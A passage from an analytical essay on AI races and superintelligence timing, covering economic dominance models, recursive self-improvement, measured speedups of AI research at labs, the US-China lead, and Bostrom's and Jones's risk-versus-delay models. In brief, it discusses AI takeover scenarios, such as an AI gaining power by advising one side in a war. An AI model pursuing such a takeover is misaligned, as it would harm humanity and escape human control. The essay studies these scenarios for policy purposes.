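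The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that a country can lose sole control of a revolutionary weapon before turning it into a permanent advantage. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because an atomic bomb cannot design the next bomb or build the factory for it, so having the bomb did not itself make the American lead grow faster.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a better case for those who believe in decisive advantages. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire, each with a few hundred men. A participant in the same discussion argues that this was not luck, because it happened twice. Others object that the conquests did not pit a few hundred men against millions, because European diseases killed huge numbers of people, the Spaniards took the rulers hostage, and large numbers of local rebels fought on the Spanish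 side.

These objections show that better weapons were not enough, but Bostrom's definition also mentions "other advantages". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, adds in the discussion that an AI trying to take over would have human allies too, and might succeed by advising one side in a world war. But historical cases like these can show only that domination by a small group is possible. The Aztecs and Incas could not copy Spanish weapons in time or strike Spain, whereas China and the United States can copy each other's weapons in time and strike each other's territory.

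### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by growing until its economy dwarfs the rest of the world's combined. Forethought examines how this could happen in an essay whose conclusions it describes as tentative.

At present the relative sizes of economies need not change much as they grow. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AGI could change this if countries can turn output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which then produce more output. Growth would keep getting faster, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. (Most economists, as Forethought acknowledges, do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.) The essay illustrates the idea with the equation

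Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so doubling an economy also doubles its growth rate. Suppose country A starts with 60% of world output and grows by 6% a year, and everyone else together starts with 40% and grows by 4%:

| Year | A's output | Everyone else's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
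| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes in the last two years, when A grows at 60% a year and then at 600%. Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take over. Forethought thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to leave the others behind, and finds it plausible that the best possible technology could double it in weeks.

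The example also shows why A has to start with more than half. Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so if the United States kept its present share of about 25%, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The American share might pass 50%, however. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now 1 to 3, by eight gives 8 to 3, which is roughly the same share. The United States and its allies together are already above 50%.

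Cutting off the rest of the world would be expensive, because every country depends on parts that others make. But if the break reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would stay the same, and with growth this fast its output would soon recover.

Copying is a more serious problem. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The workers, factories and raw materials that AI would need are mostly outside the United States. Forethought expects American companies to sell AI services to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, which would then build the new robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large,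 well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks this would most likely be done by a group of democracies, extending today's restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states.

A lead of this kind might still be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, it would stop growing and the others would catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so if one country controlled most of the rest, others could not catch up by copying its technology.

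A single company would have a harder time. Forethought imagines one with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its competitors have AI as good as its own. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. But if it doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. In a later note, Forethought says faster doubling is more plausible if AI has first improved itself very quickly.

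The essay deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would attack to stop the leader from pulling away, which is a large omission if some of them have nuclear weapons.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Sytsma's report models the same question without assuming that larger economies always grow faster. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, extent of AI use and hardware.

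In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful. Left alone, the gap in quality closes at a rate a and the gap in use closes at a rate b, because the follower copies and catches up. But wider use also provides experience that improves the leader's AI, with strength β, and better AI leads to wider use, with strength ρ. The lead keeps growing if

β × ρ > a × b

In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both 0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else happened. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ (0.81) is greater than ab (0.04) and the lead grows. In another example, a and b are both 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. There, βρ (0.005) is less than ab (0.0625), so the follower catches up. If better AI speeds up AI research enough that the quality gap widens by itself, the lead grows whatever the other values are.

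Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values from very wide ranges. In 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. AI was speeding up its own improvement in 96% of the simulations that reached this gap. In most of the rest, the leader spent its extra income on more hardware, which raised its income further.

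These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, which are wide because nobody knows the right values, so they are not probabilities. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it, and it leaves out alliances and armies. In the model, the length of a lead can matter less than whether the lead compounds. With fast investment, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap only from 46% to 62%, and the follower caught up in about 20% of runs either way.

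*Decisive Economic Advantage* also suggests that economic dominance would take years. In a shorter article with the same title, Sytsma gives a median of about ten years to a 100-fold economic gap when AI speeds up its own improvement, and about 14.5 years when it doesn't. The follower could use this time, but only if it acted early. When it waited until the leader was five times as rich, even strong measures to restrict the leader's chips and research prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases with self-improving AI, compared with 93% of cases without it.

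### Does the race have a finishing line?

Arbel and Tokson think the idea of an AI race is a mistake. The space race ended when someone landed on the Moon, but they see no comparable endpoint in AI. They argue that new weapons spread to every country that can build them, so the only way to win permanently would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. They see little sign of lasting dominance in business either, since customers switch easily between models and the leading companies keep overtaking one another.

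The technology analyst Dan Wang is sceptical for similar reasons. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he writes that China is behind the United States in AI, "but not by years". Unless superintelligence is decisive immediately, he expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. He would rather see the United States build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and get people to use AI. Sam Roggeveen, the article's author, adds that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but coming second mattered much less in the Cold War. He thinks the importance of being first in AI depends partly on which of these conflicts the relationship between China and the United States resembles.

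This argument is convincing about AI so far, but less so about superintelligence, whose strategic advantages Arbel and Tokson themselves call "potentially enormous". They answer that it would be reckless to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. That is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that the race has no end.

They also doubt that self-improving AI would give a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and say competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. The last point doesn't follow, because a rival that starts the same process seven months later will reach each stage seven months later, unless the leader slows down or the rival can go faster. If AI-run research made years of progress in those months, the leader might have time to do something irreversible with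 its lead.

A rival might not be able to catch up by copying the leader. A comment on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying depend on people who know the secrets. Once AI systems do all the sensitive work, there may be no such people left to recruit, and the leader's more advanced systems could also make cyberattacks much harder. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world, given a head start of years or perhaps months.

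According to the comment, this holds only if nobody attacks the small country or imposes a very strong embargo on it. That is a lot to assume, because the country's rivals would know they were running out of time and could try sabotage before going to war.

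## How automated AI research changes the size of a lead

People usually measure a lead in months, but how much progress a month represents depends on the speed of research. If AI systems do much of the research behind their successors, a six-month lead could represent far more progress than it does now.

Suppose a follower copies the leader's path exactly, six months late. While both move at ordinary speed, the gap between them is half a year of progress, where a year of progress is what either achieves in 12 months at that speed. Now suppose that above some threshold of capability AI can do most of the research, which then runs ten times as fast. The leader makes five years of progress in the six months after it crosses the threshold, while the follower is still approaching the threshold at ordinary speed. Once the follower has crossed too, both move at the same speed and the gap stays at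 five years of progress, even though the follower is still only six months late.

The leader might want to stop at the threshold for three months of safety work. The table shows the gap in years of progress if nobody pauses, if the leader pauses alone, and if both stop for the same three months:

| Months after the leader reaches the threshold | Nobody pauses | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
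|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

If the leader pauses alone for three months, it gives up half of the final gap, or 2.5 years of progress. If it pauses alone for nine months, the follower ends up 2.5 years ahead. A joint three-month pause preserves the whole gap but delays it by three months.

Pausing well before the threshold would reduce the leader's final lead by just as much. The leader would lose only a quarter of a year of progress at first, but it would then reach the threshold three months ahead instead of six, and its final lead would again be 2.5 years. An early pause reduces the final lead by less only if the leader can win the months back before research accelerates.

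### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, in which AI changes the world like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year lead would plausibly have been enough during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years, which technology companies quite often have. No country kept a 30-year lead in the nineteenth century because its rivals had decades to steal from an entire economy. An AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few months or years.

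In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he withdrew this argument because he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. If two identical cars accelerate up the same ramp onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use.

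In the example above, each developer sped up only when its own AI was good enough. If both had sped up tenfold on the same day, the follower would still have been half a year of progress behind, but it could have covered that distance in about 18 days. The size of the lead therefore depends a lot on who can use the AI that does the research. A leader that keeps its best model to itself may get the five-year gap, while one that rents the model to everybody gives its followers much of the same acceleration.

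Kokotajlo now thinks a decisive advantage is less likely the more widely progress is spread, but he still thinks a single company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also expects leaks and spying to speed up less than research, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier periods of rapid change. One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was crude here. If the reader is right, a follower who is only six months behind could still be hopelessly outmatched.

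### Would research keep accelerating?

The tenfold speed-up was invented. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human staff or computing power. Better AI does more research, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms give better AI. Progress keeps accelerating if

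r × e × c > 1

Here r is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. The paper's estimate of r is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and c is the number of points added by each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, about 6.5. Finally, e is the percentage increase in research effort from one more point of capability. The product of r, c and e exceeds 1 if e is more than about 15%.

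To estimate e, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, below the threshold. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the return per point also seems to be rising.

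The calculation is sensitive to r, which makes it less reassuring than it looks. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year once every stage of training is included. If that is right and research effort only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

Even feedback below the threshold makes research faster. At 9% per point and with r equal to 1, the product is just under 0.6. Each gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain nearly 0.6 times as large, which leads to another. The total is between two and two and a half times the original gain, so a leader's six months can be worth a year even without runaway growth.

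Several bottlenecks could weaken the feedback. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If AI supplies many more ideas but the number of chips stays the same, most of them will have to wait. Nobody knows how far choosing experiments well can make up for a shortage of chips, since the one attempt to estimate this from companies' spending was inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only in very large models, so progress could stall if training runs stopped growing.

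AI may also improve only part of the process. Suppose that training involves two steps, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and AI makes one of them need 100 times less. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on the improved step can save at most another 0.5, so progress speeds up only temporarily. If tenfold speed lasted only three months for each developer in the earlier example, the gap would grow to 2.75 years of progress, stay there for three months, and be back at half a year within nine months of the leader's crossing. The leader would lose most of its advantage unless it did something irreversible in that time.

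Money could strengthen the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues build on a theory by Tom Davidson of Forethought and his co-authors, which includes a loop where better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. This loop is slower than the one through research, but it can relieve a shortage of computing power. In a 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors say that the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

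### Evidence from the laboratories

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself*, so the best evidence comes from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

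According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people had done the tasks and rated how automated they were, so a model was judging its own contribution. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask for data on whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research, which the index doesn't provide either.

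Figures for use and output have the same weakness. On an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't show what OpenAI got for the money. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean research went 45 times faster. In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that using Claude internally "compounds these gains" and strengthens its lead, but a company selling shares has an incentive to say so.

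METR produced the most direct estimate after working with Anthropic from August to late October 2026, with access to training data, unreleased results and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the gain to the use of AI in research, and thought that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

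If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, a six-month lead contains a little over 11 months of progress at the earlier speed, and a three-month pause gives up nearly six months of it. At the ends of METR's range, the six-month lead contains about 8 or 18 months of progress, both far less than five years.

METR also cautioned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The estimate could also soon be too low if Claude starts to do more of the research alone.

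Waiting for people is one reason the speed-up is not larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In a later company study, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input (Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*). If a fifth of the work stays at human speed and the rest becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes only 3.6 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require people to do less than a tenth of the original work.

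Another reason may be that AI systems are best at finding the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that so far picks only the low-hanging apples. METR tested this on a small language model. People had already made its training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to speed up the training further, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Further gains were already hard to find, since people had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each additional 1%.

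None of this evidence shows how close a much larger acceleration is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out, partly because the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. A leader deciding whether to pause may not know whether a three-month pause would mean forgoing half a year of progress or several years.

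### Copying and factories

METR's estimate is for one company, and Anthropic's lead grows only if the company speeds up before its rivals do. Many rivals can use similar tools. In *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Anthropic complains that Chinese developers copy American models and use them to speed up their own research. To that extent, they share in the speedup. Anthropic could keep more of the speedup to itself by withholding its best models, as it did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but it would lose revenue that pays for chips.

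A follower can also steal or rediscover the leader's methods, which limits the gap to the progress the leader makes before that happens. If methods leak after three months and the follower can use them immediately, the gap can't exceed three months' work. That is a quarter of a year of progress at ordinary speed but 2.5 years at ten times the speed. Copying would keep the gap small only if leaks sped up too, and Kokotajlo gives a good reason to doubt that they would.

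A follower with fewer chips may not be able to use what it copies. Suppose crossing the threshold makes the leader's research ten times faster but the follower's only five times faster, and the follower crosses six months after the leader. A year after the leader crosses, it has made ten years of progress and the follower has made 2.5. The follower needs another 18 months to reach the leader's current position, so the lead has tripled from six months to 18, and it has also grown to 7.5 years of progress.

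Progress in weapons and factories would speed up much less than progress in software. Suppose that a new weapon takes 12 months to design and 30 months to put into production, and AI makes only the design work ten times faster. The total falls from 42 months to about 31. In six months, the leader would then make about eight months of progress in weapons at the old pace, even while making five years of progress in AI. Better AI might eventually speed up construction too, but this would help the leader only if it happened before the follower caught up.

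A lead in AI could give an advantage in cyberattacks almost at once, because they don't require factories. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker could use the same ability to find bugs to exploit. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in software, mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check. The leader might therefore have an enormous advantage in hacking but a modest one in anything that has to be physically built. Whether the leader could then dominate its rivals depends on the obstacles described earlier, such as nuclear weapons that are not on any network.

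### How large is the American lead?

ChinaTalk estimates the American lead for late 2026 at six or seven months. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead and called all such estimates uncertain. The gap in user ratings is small. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on models' answers, against 1,449 for Alibaba's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's. By the Elo formula used in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. But voters mostly aren't asking the models to do AI research, where the gap could be large even if it is small in conversation.

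The United States has a larger lead over China in computing power than in models. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered worth a lead of one to two years. Chinese models are closer than that because their developers copy American advances. ChinaTalk estimated that without copying they would be 13 to 14 months behind, which is within Alexander's range.

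Forecasts of the gap in computing power depend mostly on American policy. Alexander takes his from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected how much each country would add in 2026:

| Chinese access to American chips | American additions compared with Chinese additions |
|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times as much |
| Smuggling at the accustomed rate | 10 times as much |
| Direct sales of advanced chips | about 2 times as much |

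Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures leave out Google's and Amazon's chips, and the American chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or use in data centres abroad. Another study Anthropic cites forecasts that the United States will have about 11 times China's computing power if it tightens its restrictions.

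Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models by 2028 if chip restrictions are tightened and less copying of models takes place. Without these changes, it expects a gap of only a few months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Alexander, whose account is less partisan, expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, so the American advantage in chips may not last.

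Alexander uses these numbers to argue that safety rules would barely affect the race. The laws under discussion when he wrote required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. After asking people at AI laboratories, he estimated that complying would add about 1% to the cost of training, and he allowed another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

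If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and time scales with the logarithm of the advantage, a fall from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. If Alexander's estimate is too low by a factor of five and the rules reduce the advantage by 10%, the lead shrinks by two weeks to a month. A fall from 10 to 2, which is roughly what he fears from chip sales, would eventually shorten it by 8 to 17 months. Opposing safety rules because of China is therefore hard to reconcile with supporting the sale of advanced chips to it.

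Acceleration increases the amount of progress lost to the rules, but the loss is still small. If the rules made research 2% slower during six months at ten times the ordinary speed, they would reduce progress by about five weeks out of five years, measured at the ordinary speed. Alexander's 2% estimate applies to rules of this kind and not to a pause or a limit on research, so it would be a mistake to cite it for a measure that stops training for months.

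He describes China's present strategy as following one or two years behind in models and winning by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. This is sensible if progress continues at roughly its usual speed. If a one-year gap came to equal ten years of progress, better use of much weaker models would probably not make up for it.

### The price of slowing alone

Faster research raises Δq, the increase in the rival's chance of winning when the leader slows down. Suppose that each year of progress the leader gives up raises that chance by 4 percentage points, and that a safe victory by the rival would be half as bad as a catastrophe. At ordinary speed, a three-month pause gives up a quarter of a year of progress and raises the rival's chance by 1 point, so it must cut the risk of catastrophe by half a point to break even. If research runs ten times as fast, the same pause gives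 up 2.5 years of progress and raises the rival's chance by 10 points, so it must cut the risk by 5 points. With METR's speedup of 1.9 times, it must cut the risk by about one point.

Δp, the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, probably rises too. If safety research still depends on people working at human speed, they would have only about five weeks for each year's worth of progress at today's pace if AI research became ten times faster. Three extra months would then give them as much time as they would otherwise have during 2.5 years' worth of progress. If AI speeds up safety research as well, three months would contain 2.5 years of safety work at today's pace, provided that researchers can trust the systems doing it. Developers could also give safety a larger share of their chips during a pause. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic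 used for AI research and development, according to Raj.

Faster AI research increases both the benefit and the disadvantage of slowing down alone, so it does not settle whether a leader should do so. A joint pause reduces the leader's own risk by as much as pausing alone would, also reduces the follower's, and preserves the gap between them, so Δq stays near zero however fast research becomes. In the example with a tenfold speed-up, the follower's participation saves the leader a loss equivalent to 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk, compared with half a point at ordinary speed. The faster AI research becomes, the more the leader should be willing to offer for an agreement, and the more it loses if it pauses and the follower does not.

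## What delay costs if AI speeds up science

Even if every rival slowed down too, people would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. This loss is the term d·B in the accounting, and it could be very large. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the central idea of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. If medicine advanced at that speed, patients would get treatments decades earlier. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths that could have been prevented.

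### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a much larger loss from delay. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star. On these estimates, humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling these stars.

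Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the total amount of well-being to be as large as possible, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of developing technology quickly. A delay loses a tiny part of a future that could last for billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or 10 million years. Bostrom therefore thinks that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, d·B is negligible next to Δp·L, however many diseases AI could cure.

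The same paper considers a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because it harms existing people, not because it prevents new people from existing. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom thought this should lead them to emphasize speed more. Häggström finds Bostrom's recent arguments for speed very uncharacteristic, but they develop a point Bostrom made in 2003.

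### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model, which he calls go/no-go, has only two options: launch a superintelligence now, or never. Without it, people now alive have 40 years left on average. With it, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives them another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives a longer expected life if

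(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. This is slightly too low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood, but even with 50 years the limit would be 96%. The 1,400-year figure is more questionable because it depends on nothing else going badly wrong for over a millennium. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of some other disaster killing everyone, the average would fall below 600 years and the limit to about 93%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to reverse, the limit would be 33%.

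In general, launching is better if x is less than 1 − V₀/V₁, where V₀ is the value of a person's life without superintelligence and V₁ is its value with superintelligence. If life with superintelligence is twice as valuable, the limit on x is 50%. If it is ten times as valuable, the limit is 90%. The 97% limit is therefore correct only if a life 35 times as long is also 35 times as valuable.

One reason to doubt this is that people often care less about the distant future. In the formulas, a discount rate of 3% works like an extra 3% chance of dying each year. The 40 years are then worth only 18, and the 1,400 years only 33, because years more than a century away count for almost nothing. The limit falls to 44%. In the table, Bostrom gives the first two limits himself, and the others follow from his formulas:

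| Assumptions | Value of life without superintelligence, in years | Value of life with it, in years | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| No discounting, and a gain of only 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Discounting at 1.5% a year | 25 | 64 | 61% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| Discounting at 3%, and later life is twice as good | 18 | 65 | 72% |
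| Discounting at 5% a year | 13 | 20 | 32% |

Another reason is that an extra year may be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom raises the number of years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then 14 times as valuable as one of 40, and the limit is 93%. This adjustment makes little difference by itself, but combined with a 3% discount rate it lowers the limit to 35%.

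The power of 0.74 may overvalue long lives. It implies that people with 40 years left should accept almost a 40% chance of immediate death in return for 80 years. Bostrom says few people would accept a 50% chance of death on these terms, and 40% doesn't seem much more attractive. Nobody can test such a function on lives that last for centuries. Someone who thought 1,400 years only 10% better than a normal lifespan should refuse any risk of death above 9% to get them.

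Some people think that a person has had a full life after about 70 years and gains little from living longer. Bostrom replies that they are probably thinking of the illness and loneliness that now come with old age, which rejuvenation could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to keep living, though only weak evidence of how much anyone would value their thousandth year.

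People now alive also have different interests. At a 3% discount rate, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 76%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 34%. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose, and the old and the sick also have less time to wait.

### The price of one year

The go/no-go model compares launching now with never launching, while most people who want a slowdown want to launch later. Bostrom has other models for how long to wait, but the loss from a one-year delay is easy to estimate. Each year 62 million people die, about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would save everyone as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. A one-year delay would then benefit people now alive if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage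 points. If the risk is 15%, a year of safety work would have to remove only about a twentieth of it.

Bostrom's formulas make short delays look more harmful than this. He assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 remaining years of life, which together imply that 2.5% of people die every year. That is more than three times the real figure, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged and their risk of dying is still low. The error matters a lot when the alternative is to launch in a year or two, though it matters little when the alternative is never to launch.

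So even someone who cares only about people now alive and has very high hopes for AI medicine could support Amodei's extra year or two. Their main worry should be a delay that achieves nothing or never ends. Bostrom worries that a pause presented as brief could turn into a permanent ban. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, on his undiscounted figures that chance alone would reduce the expected gains of people now alive by nearly 5%, several times the loss from the year itself.

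### Who is left out, and who gets to decide?

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and defers that analysis to later work, but Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if policymakers might act on it.

The omission changes the result enormously. Suppose that future generations are worth F extra years for each person now alive, that extinction would destroy this value, and that humanity would keep it if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Launching now is then better than never launching only if

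x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

If F is 1,400, the limit falls from 97% to 49%. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years at its present size, F is a million and the limit is 0.14%. Bostrom could answer that humanity might not survive that long without superintelligence, or might never settle the stars. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to ban superintelligence forever, but a much weaker one to someone who wants to build it ten years later, because the delay would leave almost all of that future intact.

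Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His formula therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to the certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years either way, slightly more than 40. Almost everyone would consider it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for this gain, so why should the gamble be acceptable? The gamble may even be worse, since some 250 million survivors could have descendants and extinction would leave none.

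Defenders of the gamble could reply that killing people is different from letting a technology develop, but this is a weak reply because someone who launches a system that is very likely to kill everyone is hardly a bystander. A better reply is that the objection would also rule out road traffic. Most people accept traffic, which kills more than a million people a year, but they would never agree to execute a million people a year in exchange for cars. If a risk shared by everyone is morally different from deliberately killing a known number of people, we can't judge the risk by our horror at the killing. The objection still shows that a higher life expectancy is not enough to make a gamble right. Bostrom agrees that his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

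Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built a superintelligence. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, a developer who went ahead for people's own good would be overruling them. But he offers no survey to support this guess, and people's answers might depend heavily on whether they were reminded that they are going to die anyway. A majority could also vote for a delay that a minority of old and sick people would not survive, so waiting needs a justification too, even though consent still matters.

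### Income and lifespan in Jones's model

Bostrom asks how much risk a longer life is worth. The Stanford economist Chad Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts by asking how much risk a higher income is worth. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by a rate g for every year people use it, and each year of use also brings a probability δ of extinction. People should continue as long as

g ≥ δ × v

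Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at $250,000 and puts annual consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 6%, so people should go on using it. As they get richer, they value staying alive more and extra consumption less, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10.

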